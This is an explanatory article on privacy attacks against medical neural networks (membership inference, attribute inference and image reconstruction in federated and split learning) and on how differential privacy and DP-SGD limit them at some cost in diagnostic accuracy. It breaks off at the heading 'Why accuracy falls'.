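# Differential privacy and other defences against inference attacks on medical neural networks, and their cost in diagnostic accuracy

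## What can an attacker learn from a medical neural network?

An inference attack on a medical neural network is an attempt to learn something about a patient from the network itself, or from the numbers that computers exchange while they train or run it. Without breaking into the hospital's records, an attacker with only a predicted probability, a downloaded model file or a stored message between the computers may be able to show that a person's data helped to train the model, find evidence of a hidden attribute such as a genotype, or produce a rough copy of a scan. Most defences add random noise or restrict the information released, and both can make diagnoses less accurate.

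A hospital might train a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The network receives each image as a grid of brightness values and processes it in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines them and passes the results on, and the last layer outputs a probability of pneumonia, such as 78%. The intermediate numbers that an image produces are its activations.

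To set a network's weights, a training program runs labelled images through the network and measures how far each prediction is from the radiologist's label. It then computes a gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The program shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Because the gradients are computed from the images, both the gradients and the finished weights contain traces of those images.

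### Where patient data can leak

Suppose the hospital offers its model through a prediction interface, where a doctor uploads an X-ray and gets a probability back. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, describe this as a popular way to deploy such models and point out that an untrusted user can mount an attack just by observing predictions. Security researchers call this black-box access, meaning that the user can query the model but cannot inspect its internals.

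Releasing the weights gives an attacker white-box access, which means they can inspect every layer and run the model without limit. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reviews earlier work in which attacks that used only the model's outputs identified who was in the training set nearly as well as white-box attacks did.

Attackers have two more opportunities when hospitals train a model together. In federated learning, a central server sends each hospital a copy of the current model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images and returns only an update, either a gradient or the changed weights. The server averages the updates and sends out the next version. The images stay at the hospital, but the updates depend on them, and *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards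 and Technology (NIST), shows cases in which researchers recovered near-perfect approximations of training images from updates.

Split learning divides the network instead. Each hospital keeps the layers from the input up to a chosen cut layer and sends that layer's activations to a server, which holds the rest of the network (*Distributed Learning Approaches for Automated Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, 2021). During training, the server sends back the gradients at the cut layer so that the hospital can adjust its own layers. Poirot, Vepakomma and colleagues brought the method to medicine in *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019). In their U-shaped variant, the hospital also keeps the last layers, so the diagnostic labels never leave it either.

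Poirot and colleagues' results show why hospitals want to collaborate. They divided the training part of a set of 9,000 retinal photographs equally among up to 50 simulated participants. With 50 participants, split learning correctly classified 85.9% of the validation images as normal or abnormal, compared with 58.8% for participants who trained alone. Training together also gave better results than training alone on 156,535 chest X-rays.

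Poirot and colleagues described the activations that leave the hospital as "obfuscated", which now looks too optimistic. The server in split learning receives the activations of every example, as *LightSplit* (2026) stresses, whereas a federated server receives updates that already pool many examples. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, warn that an attacker with access to these activations could approximate the original medical images. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) tested this on three medical imaging datasets. The attacker followed the protocol, kept the activations from the first round of training, and used a second network to reconstruct the images from them. The reconstructions were closest to the originals when there was no defence. The test favoured the attacker, because the second network learned from pairs of activations and true images, and a real server would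 need a source of such pairs.

Which of these routes of attack matter depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see, know and change. Knolle and colleagues exclude attackers who can read weights or training updates, arguing that careful deployment prevents access to both. That is reasonable for a hospital that trains its model alone and shares only predictions. A hospital in a federated or split network cannot assume this, because it routinely sends updates or activations to another party.

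### Three attacks

In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record, such as a copy of a neighbour's X-ray, and tries to learn one fact about the neighbour's past: whether that record was in the training set. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) formalise this as a game in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate (the share of training records correctly called members) minus the false positive rate (the share of fresh records wrongly called members). The advantage is zero for blind guessing and close to one for a perfect attack.

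In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a patient's record and tries to infer the missing part. The attacker typically knows the patient's age, sex and treatment, and might try to infer a genotype, as in a much-cited study of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. A correct guess does not prove that the model leaked information, because anyone who knows the population well can often fill in a missing value without the model, which statisticians call imputation.

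*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attribute inference with imputation, which doesn't use the model, on Texas hospital data. The attacker tried to identify Hispanic patients, and the score was the percentage of the attacker's 100 most confident picks that were right. With 5,000 records from the same population, the attacker scored 62% by imputation, 60% with black-box access to the model and 64% with white-box access. With only 50 records, the scores were 24%, 33% and 50%. So the model helps mainly an attacker who knows little about the population. Such an attacker extracts mostly a statistical pattern, which applies just as well to people who never gave the hospital any data.

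An inversion attack, also called reconstruction, tries to recover an input image from a network's gradients, weights, activations or outputs. The result depends a good deal on which of these the attacker has. Classical model inversion of a trained classifier produces a typical member of a class, which resembles the training images but isn't any one of them (NIST, 2025). Researchers have since reconstructed actual training samples from the weights of some networks. Gradients and activations carry a greater risk because they are computed from particular images, which the attack tries to recover.

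### Why confidence gives a training record away

Membership inference works because training reduces a model's error on the training records in particular. The model learns general patterns, such as the look of pneumonia, but it also fits the quirks of individual images, such as an odd rib or a badly placed label. As a result, it is often slightly more confident about records from its training set than about new ones. A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data.

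High confidence alone is weak evidence that an image was in the training set, because any competent model gives a textbook case of pneumonia a high probability whether or not it was trained on that image. The attacker needs to know what confidence to expect for the particular image, and Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found a way to estimate it. They trained stand-ins for the target model on similar data, calling them shadow models, though later papers often call them reference models. Because they had chosen the training sets, they could observe how such models behave on data inside and outside those sets, and they trained another classifier to distinguish the two.

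Newer attacks make the comparison record by record. Suppose reference models trained without a particular X-ray give it a 70 to 80% chance of pneumonia, and those trained with it give 90 to 95%. If the hospital's model gives 93%, the X-ray was probably in its training set. The Likelihood-Ratio Attack (LiRA) is a statistical test of this kind. It measures how much more likely the observed confidence is under one group of models than under the other. Jebreel and Sánchez describe it as the state of the art when the attacker can train many reference models.

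Shokri and colleagues tried their attack on data from Texas hospital stays. They used Google's cloud service to train the target model on 10,000 records to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. The model was right for 66% of the training records and 51% of new ones. Half the records used to test the attack were training records, so guessing would make half of the "member" verdicts correct. The attack's "member" verdicts were correct more than 60% of the time for most procedures, more than 70% for half of them and more than 85% for over 20. The same attack performed at about chance, with 50.3% correct, against a census model that was almost equally accurate on training records and new ones.

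The size of the gap only partly explains the leakage. In the same experiments on shopping data, one of the models from Amazon's service overfitted more than the Google model but leaked less. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but that the attack can also succeed without it.

How much of this carries over to a well-made model in real use? Jebreel and Sánchez think much less than the literature suggests. They retrained the usual benchmark models with standard measures against overfitting, made the attacker set the decision threshold without help from the target's own data, and assumed that members are at most 10% of the people under suspicion. LiRA's positive verdicts became far less reliable. The last assumption does a lot of the work. If $p$ is the share of members among the candidates, the chance that a "member" verdict is right is

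$$\frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Let the training set hold 1,000 of a region's 100,000 inhabitants, and let an attack catch 10% of them while it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then names 100 members and 99 outsiders, and a verdict is right about half the time. In a test with equal numbers of members and outsiders, the usual set-up in the literature, the same attack would be right 99% of the time.

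Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, go further and call these attacks weak threats under realistic conditions. That conclusion seems too optimistic for medicine. The retrained models classified everyday pictures, traffic signs and purchases, and the main results are averages over all records. Knolle and colleagues also took care to prevent overfitting, but they found near-perfect attack success for a small group of patients in medical datasets where average success was close to guessing. A low share of training-set members among the candidates also protects less when the attacker already has reason to suspect that a particular person is a member.

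### When membership is a diagnosis

If the pneumonia model was trained on every chest X-ray that the hospital took in ten years, membership in the training set reveals little more than that a person once had an X-ray there. Membership reveals more when everyone in the training set has the same disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training set has cancer, so a successful membership attack reveals that the target has cancer. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that this can happen even if the data has no column marked "disease". The attacker only needs to know how the hospital chose patients for the training set, which a published paper will usually state.

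Domingo-Ferrer nevertheless doubts that such inferences are ever certain. Unless the training set covers a whole population, the record that the attacker recognises may belong to somebody else of the same age, sex and postcode, so the person the attacker suspects can plausibly deny having been in it. This objection is reasonable for short tables of common attributes but much weaker for images, since two people are unlikely to have the same chest X-ray. An uncertain inference can also cause harm, because an employer or insurer might act on a strong suspicion.

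### Training patients and diagnosed patients

Membership inference exposes patients whose records trained the model, and the risk lasts as long as anyone can query the model or holds a copy of it. Federated learning does not remove this risk. It keeps the images at each hospital during training, but the finished weights still depend on every participating hospital's patients. Knolle and colleagues state that federated learning provides no protection against the attacks they study. Encrypting the updates hospitals send during training would not help either, because the final model would be the same. The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting trained models in privacy-preserving federated learning* (2024) calls limits on what the trained model reveals "output privacy" and treats them as a necessary part of any complete federated system.

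Patients who are diagnosed with a finished model may have contributed nothing to its training, but they are still at risk when the hospital runs part of the model on someone else's computer. For example, the hospital might run the first layers on an X-ray locally and send the resulting activations to a cloud server, which is supposed to return a pneumonia score. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) describes the problem of trusting the server to infer only this score, when it could also use the activations to infer something more sensitive or to reconstruct the image.

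A defence can protect only the patients whose data trained the network, or only the new patients whose scans it later analyses. Adding noise during training limits how much each training patient's data affects the weights, but it doesn't protect the activations computed from a new patient's scan and sent to the cloud. Adding noise to those activations only when the model is in use doesn't change how much the weights reveal about the training patients.

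Some inferences can be made about anyone, whether or not their data trained the model. If a model captures a real link between visible traits and a disease, anyone can apply that link to any member of the population, and Shokri and colleagues argue that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent this. In a clinic, making such inferences is the model's purpose. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, want a model to infer tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data.

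Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested a language model that they had trained further on 378,000 clinical notes. An attacker who knew only public facts such as age and occupation could recover sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. An attacker who knew what a billing clerk or a relative might know (name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice) could tell training patients with an abortion on record from those without in 91% of pairs, and those with HIV on record from those without in 82%. To separate leaks from ordinary inference, the researchers ran the same test for each diagnosis on patients outside the training set, matched for age, sex and number of notes. Only the attacker's additional success on training patients, compared with this group, counts as a leak from their own records.

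### Measuring diagnostic accuracy

The accuracy lost to a defence is the difference in accuracy between the protected model and a non-private baseline, the same kind of model trained without the defence. Researchers measure accuracy in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the pneumonia model classifies 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia. It flags 80 of those and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy images and correctly clears the other 810.

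| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 810 / 900 | 0.90 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (80 × 810 − 90 × 20) / √(170 × 100 × 900 × 830) | 0.56 |
| Dice score | 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 90 + 20) | 0.59 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Plain accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. It is 89% here, but a model that never flags anyone would reach 90%, so accuracy is misleading when a disease is rare. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 being no better than chance. The Dice score measures overlap and is used mainly for segmentation, where a network outlines a tumour or an organ pixel by pixel. If the 1,000 X-rays were instead 1,000 pixels, with 100 inside the true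 outline, the same counts would give a Dice score of 0.59.

All four figures depend on the threshold at which the model raises an alarm, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and if the diseased image scores higher in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores are no better than chance.

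AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while the probabilities are wrong. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often the disease occurs. If a model gives each of 50 images a 78% chance of pneumonia, about 39 should show it. If only 25 do, the model is overconfident, and a doctor who takes the percentage at face value will overtreat.

Privacy researchers also use AUROC to measure how well attacks work, so a higher value means a greater privacy risk for the patient. Knolle and colleagues define the AUROC for a single record as the chance that a model trained on that record is more confident about it than a model trained without it.

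## What does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy (DP) limits every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. A failed attack on a model cannot give that assurance, because somebody may later design a better one, and a hospital cannot recall a model file it has already shared. DP is a mathematical property of the procedure that turns patient records into a published result, such as a count, a table or the weights of a neural network. A procedure has this property if any result it produces would have been nearly as likely if any one person's data had been left out.

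### A coin toss that protects an answer

Survey researchers used the idea behind differential privacy long before anyone defined it. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, illustrate it with randomised response, a method for asking embarrassing questions. Suppose a clinic wants to know how many of its patients use illegal drugs. Each patient tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the patient tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

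A drug user answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and a non-user with probability 1/4, so anyone who said "yes" can plausibly attribute the answer to the coin. The clinic can still estimate the share of patients who use drugs, because it knows these probabilities. If that share is $p$, the expected share of "yes" answers is $1/4 + p/2$. When 35% of patients say "yes", the clinic estimates that about 20% use drugs.

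In randomised response, a "yes" is three times as likely from a user as from a non-user. DP limits ratios of this kind to $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Since 3 is about $e^{1.1}$, randomised response has an ε of about 1.1.

Exact answers cannot give this protection, even when they cover thousands of people. Dwork and Roth describe an attacker who asks how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two totals reveals whether X has the trait.

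### The definition

A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In words, the probability that $M$ gives a result in $S$ when run on $D$ is at most e to the epsilon times the probability that it does so when run on $D'$, plus delta. For a medical network, $M$ is the training program and its result is the trained weights. $D$ and $D'$ are neighbours if they are identical except for one extra record in one of them. $S$ can be any set of results that an attacker might look for, such as all weights that make the network give a certain X-ray more than a 90% chance of showing pneumonia. The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

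The probabilities come only from the procedure's random choices, so the limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, even if they know every other record in the dataset.

A smaller ε means a stronger limit. One person's data can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 times at ε = 8. Some papers define neighbours by replacing one record with another. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so the same procedure can have up to twice the ε under that definition.

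The δ term permits small exceptions to the ratio. A procedure that picks one of $n$ patients at random and publishes that patient's whole file satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so Dwork and Roth call values of δ around 1/n "very dangerous". Medical studies often choose such values anyway. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, used δ = 0.001 for a network trained on 975 abdominal CT scans. They correctly point out that the noise in private training does not fail in this catastrophic way, but readers can tell only if they know which kind of noise the study used, because the same ε and δ would also fit the procedure that publishes a file.

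### How much noise is enough

The noise has to hide the largest change that one record could make to the result, called the sensitivity. Adding or removing one patient changes a count of pneumonia cases by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1 whether the hospital has a hundred patients or a million.

The Laplace mechanism adds random noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count, the noise stays within 3 of zero 95% of the time at ε = 1, and within 30 at ε = 0.1. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 2,000 pneumonia cases, but it makes a count of 12 patients with a rare disease useless. Privacy reduces accuracy less in a large group because the noise does not grow with the count.

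The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from the familiar bell curve. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, give the usual formula for a sufficient standard deviation,

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta_2 \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta_2$ is the sensitivity and ln is the natural logarithm. The standard proof covers values of ε below 1, and for larger values software computes the noise numerically. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, a count needs a standard deviation of about 9.7, compared with 2.8 for Laplace noise at the same ε.

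Gaussian noise is the better choice when a procedure releases many numbers at once. The Laplace mechanism scales its noise to the sum of the absolute changes that one record can make to those numbers. The Gaussian mechanism uses the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squares), which can be far smaller. For example, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' chest X-ray network has 4.9 million weights. If a change of length 1 is spread evenly across them, the absolute changes add up to about 2,200, and the Laplace noise on every weight would have to be scaled to that total.

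Gaussian noise can never achieve δ = 0. The possible results with and without one patient's data form two bell curves whose centres lie slightly apart. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ratio between the curves grows without limit far out in the tails, although results there almost never occur. The δ term accounts for these results. The analyst chooses where the tails begin, so the same noise fits many (ε, δ) pairs. The draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) gives an example in which one noise setting yields both ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 and ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰.

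### What spends the privacy budget

Every new analysis of the same records reveals a little more about them. Under the basic rule of composition, the ε and δ values each add up, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this total to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system, where a part with a larger share gives more accurate results and leaves less for the rest. Training a network takes thousands of noisy steps, and simple addition overstates their combined privacy loss, so researchers use tighter accounting.

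A calculation on a result that is already private causes no further loss of privacy, as long as it doesn't use the records again. This property is called post-processing, and Dwork and Roth prove it as follows. Let $f$ be any such calculation, and let $T$ be the set of private results that $f$ turns into an answer in $S$. Then $f$ gives an answer in $S$ exactly when the private result is in $T$. The definition already limits how much one record can change the probability that the result is in $T$, so the same ε and δ apply to $f$.

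Querying a DP-trained model uses no further privacy budget, because each prediction is calculated from the weights and the new patient's X-ray, without going back to the training records. Mohammadi and colleagues, who reviewed 74 medical studies, contradict themselves on this point. In their theory section they write that queries are "pure post-processing" and use no further budget. In their discussion they write that repeated queries "incrementally consume the privacy budget", and they recommend that hospitals reject further queries once it runs out. A hospital that did so would lose a diagnostic tool without protecting any training patient better.

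Repeated queries don't cancel out the noise in a DP-trained model, although Mohammadi and colleagues also worry that a malicious user could use them to do so. The noise entered the weights during training and stays fixed, so the same X-ray gets the same 78% however often somebody submits it. The guarantee already covers an attacker who downloads the weights and makes unlimited queries. Repeated queries are a danger in a system that adds fresh noise to each answer, because the average of many noisy answers approaches the true one.

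A hospital consumes more of the privacy budget when it uses the training records again, whether to train the model further or to recalibrate its probabilities. If the hospital instead trains the model without DP and adds noise to each prediction, every query consumes budget, because the model's weights still contain unprotected information about the training patients.

### From ε to an attacker's chances

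Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour's X-ray was in the training set, which makes the odds 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability if the X-ray was in the set to its probability if it was not. With δ = 0, that ratio can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the attacker's certainty after seeing the model is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

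This limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. It depends heavily on the attacker's starting point. An attacker who begins at 1% can reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1 but still 97% at ε = 8.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, interpret the definition as a limit on a statistical test. Let $S$ be all the results that make an attack answer "member". Then the left side of the definition is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), the probability on the right is its false positive rate (FPR), and

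$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Applying the definition to the attack's "non-member" answers gives a second limit, which Terada and colleagues write as $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \text{FPR} - \delta)$. The smaller of the two limits applies. The table uses δ = 0.

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
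| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attack that mislabels one non-member in a thousand as a member can correctly identify fewer than three members in a thousand. At ε = 8, the inequality rules out almost nothing. These rates describe what would happen to one fixed patient if the hospital trained the model many times, with and without that patient's record. The limits therefore hold for each patient, even the most unusual one in the dataset, rather than only on average.

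### Why a large ε may still protect patients

The last row of the table is a worst case, and Gaussian noise usually protects better than its (ε, δ) pair suggests. For the redistricting data from the 2020 US census, the Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. On those two numbers alone, an attack with a 1% false positive rate could identify nearly everyone. Terada and colleagues went back to the original accounting of the noise and found that, at this false positive rate, the noise gives the same protection as ε = 4.25 with δ = 0. The true positive rate can then be at most about 70%, which is still weak protection.

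The same applies at values common in medicine. For a single release with Gaussian noise set to give exactly ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001, the formulas that Terada and colleagues use for such noise give an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate a maximum true positive rate of about 8%, compared with 99.97% in the table.

The protection also depends on how likely an attacker is to guess correctly without the model. Membership has only two possible answers, so an attacker begins with a fair chance of guessing right. Suppose another attacker wants a patient's exact combination of 20 yes-or-no diagnoses, and all of the roughly one million combinations are equally likely. With δ = 0, a model trained at ε = 8 can raise the chance of a correct guess at most 2,981-fold, to 0.3%. An attacker who already knows 18 of the 20 diagnoses starts at 25%, and the same ε then gives little protection. In *Unifying Re-Identification,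 Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) derive limits that take this starting chance into account, and find the older methods for translating ε into such risks "overly pessimistic".

An ε of 8 is not a strong guarantee against membership inference. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments have used values up to 20, but experiments have shown that values towards the upper end do not always give meaningful protection.

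### What stays outside the guarantee

DP limits only the additional risk from taking part in a study. If a patient would face a 2% chance of losing her insurance anyway, joining a study with δ = 0 can raise it to at most 2.2% when ε = 0.1, and to at most 5.4% when ε = 1. DP does not prevent inferences that apply to people whether or not they are in the training set. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer and an insurer then raises a known smoker's premiums, Dwork and Roth do not consider this a breach of his privacy.

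The guarantee also does not cover the patient being diagnosed, whose X-ray is in neither of the training sets that the definition compares. If the X-ray is sent to a cloud server, the server receives all of it, however small ε is.

The original records also remain as exposed as before. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the stored data would nullify the guarantee, and that DP does not protect other statistics that the hospital publishes from the same records without noise.

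### One image or one patient

The protection a given ε provides depends on what counts as a single record. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients, an average of more than four each, and their guarantee for that dataset covers one image. Their CT dataset had one scan per patient, so its guarantee covers the whole person.

Dwork and Roth prove that with δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. A patient with four X-rays in a training set protected at ε = 1 per image has the weaker guarantee of ε = 4, and the limit on an attacker's certainty rises from 73% to 98%. If δ is above zero, it grows faster than ε, in this case about 80-fold. A hospital can obtain a guarantee for whole patients by capping how many images each one contributes and adding enough noise to cover them all, but this reduces accuracy.

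### Judging a claim of differential privacy

No value of ε can support a promise that re-identifying anyone in a database is impossible, which is what a software vendor claims in an example from NIST. The agency's final guidance on evaluating such claims was published in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to the 2023 draft, ε is only one part of a claim, and the unit of protection is in many ways more important. The draft advises against comparing ε values unless δ and the unit match, and recommends that organisations publish the original noise parameters so that others can redo the conversion. It also recommends well-tested software libraries, because small programming errors can break the guarantee.

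*We Need a Standard* (2025) lists nine kinds of information that experts want with any claim of differential privacy, including the privacy parameters, the unit of privacy, the mechanism and the remaining accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues found that more than a third of medical studies using methods other than the standard private training algorithm omitted essential details such as ε and δ or the accounting method.

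Suppose one hospital advertises a pneumonia model with ε = 3 per image, and another advertises one with ε = 6 per patient, both with δ = 0. If the first hospital's patients have up to four X-rays each, its guarantee for a whole patient can be as weak as ε = 12, so the second hospital offers better protection even though its advertised ε is twice as large.

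## How does private training work, and why does it lower accuracy?

Most medical studies that train a neural network with differential privacy use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step of ordinary training, DP-SGD also limits how much any one training example, such as an X-ray, can change the weights, then adds random noise to hide the remaining effect.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues adapted the method to deep networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). They add noise during training rather than to the finished weights because there is generally no useful limit on how much one record can change those weights, so noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless.

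### One training step

A single step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch. It includes each of the N training records independently with probability q, so the batch size varies around B = qN.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that is longer than the clipping norm C to length C. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
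4. It adds up the clipped gradients, and adds to every number in the sum an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by B and uses this noisy average to update the weights as in ordinary training. The learning rate sets the size of the update.
6. It records how much of the privacy budget the step has used.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$ and $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is its length, the program updates the weights with

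$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where the last term is the noise. Adding or removing one record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, so the sum has a sensitivity of C and the Gaussian mechanism applies to it. The noise is always σ times the sensitivity, which is why ε depends on σ and not on C.

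The program has to clip each gradient separately to limit the influence of a single patient. Clipping the averaged gradient, as ordinary training sometimes does for stability, would not achieve this. Computing the separate gradients is the slowest part of DP-SGD, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide by Google researchers.

Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, because the exact sum still changes when one patient leaves the dataset. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how much training text an attack could extract from language models trained with clipping alone or with full DP-SGD. For text that appeared 50 times in the training data of one model, Gemma-3, the attack extracted 83% with clipping alone and 62% without clipping. Across the models, full DP-SGD reduced extraction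 far more than clipping alone did, but it also made the models less useful.

### How large is the noise?

Mohammadi and colleagues print the noise outside the bracket in the formula, so that it is added to the average gradient instead of the sum. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) does the same. These are probably slips in the write-up, because the algorithms of both Abadi and Ponomareva add the noise to the sum. With the second paper's batch size of 128, the noise as printed would be 128 times too large, and anyone who programmed the formula that way would get far stronger privacy than the reported ε indicates and probably a useless model.

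Even when correctly scaled, the noise can be longer than the gradient. In a network with a million weights, a clipping norm of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of σ = 1, the noise added to each coordinate of the summed gradients has a standard deviation of 1. The whole noise vector therefore has a length of about 1,000, the square root of a million. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to about 1 for a batch of 1,000 and about 10 for a batch of 100, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1.

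Training can still succeed because the noise points in a new random direction at every step, while the useful part of the gradient tends to point the same way for a while. Suppose the average clipped gradient has length 1 and keeps its direction for 100 steps. The useful parts then add up to a length of 100. The noise partly cancels, so it grows only tenfold over those steps, to about 10 with batches of 1,000 and about 100, as long as the useful part, with batches of 100.

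### Accounting for thousands of steps

A program called a privacy accountant converts the noise multiplier, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T into a total ε for a chosen δ. It relies on two facts that make this total much smaller than the sum of the individual steps' ε values. First, a record that enters each batch with a probability of 1% takes part in only about 1% of the steps, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. Second, the privacy loss of each step is random.

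The privacy loss is the logarithm of the probability ratio that DP limits. It is close to zero for most draws of the noise and only occasionally large. Over thousands of steps, high and low losses partly cancel. Mohammadi and colleagues note that the total therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

Abadi and colleagues used this in their moments accountant. At each step it computes several averages of the privacy loss, some of which give much more weight to rare large losses. The logarithms of these averages add up from step to step, and the accountant converts the totals into ε and δ at the end. Most medical studies use Rényi differential privacy, a more general form of the same method. Newer accountants compute the whole distribution of the total loss numerically, which gives a tighter bound.

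A better accounting method can give a much lower ε for the same noise and trained model. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the basic composition rule gives an ε of more than 200. Abadi and colleagues calculated 9.34 with the best earlier theorem and 1.26 with the moments accountant. A lower ε in a newer study may therefore partly reflect a better accountant.

These calculations assume that the program picks each batch by independent random draws. Most training software instead shuffles the records and works through them in batches of fixed size, which is faster. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most implementations do this but report ε as if they had drawn independently. Ponomareva and colleagues trace the practice to Abadi's own experiments. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees,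 so the true ε can be higher than the reported one.

Ertan and van Dijk also prove a lower limit on the noise needed to keep a worst-case attacker from gaining a large advantage. In one pass through shuffled data with M steps, σ must be at least $1/\sqrt{2 \ln M}$. For 1,000 steps, this threshold is about 0.27, and below it the attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at least 45 percentage points. This attacker sees the noisy update from every step, as a server in federated learning might. A hospital that trains alone and releases only the finished model reveals less, but the standard accountants calculate the same privacy loss in both cases.

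Hospitals also use the patients' records when they try out different settings. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend choosing the settings on similar public data, which uses no privacy budget. If a hospital has to use the private records, every trial run should use DP-SGD, and the reported guarantee should ideally cover all the runs. With one method, the total privacy loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs. A study that tries 50 settings on patient data but reports only the best run's ε understates its total privacy loss.

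### Why accuracy falls

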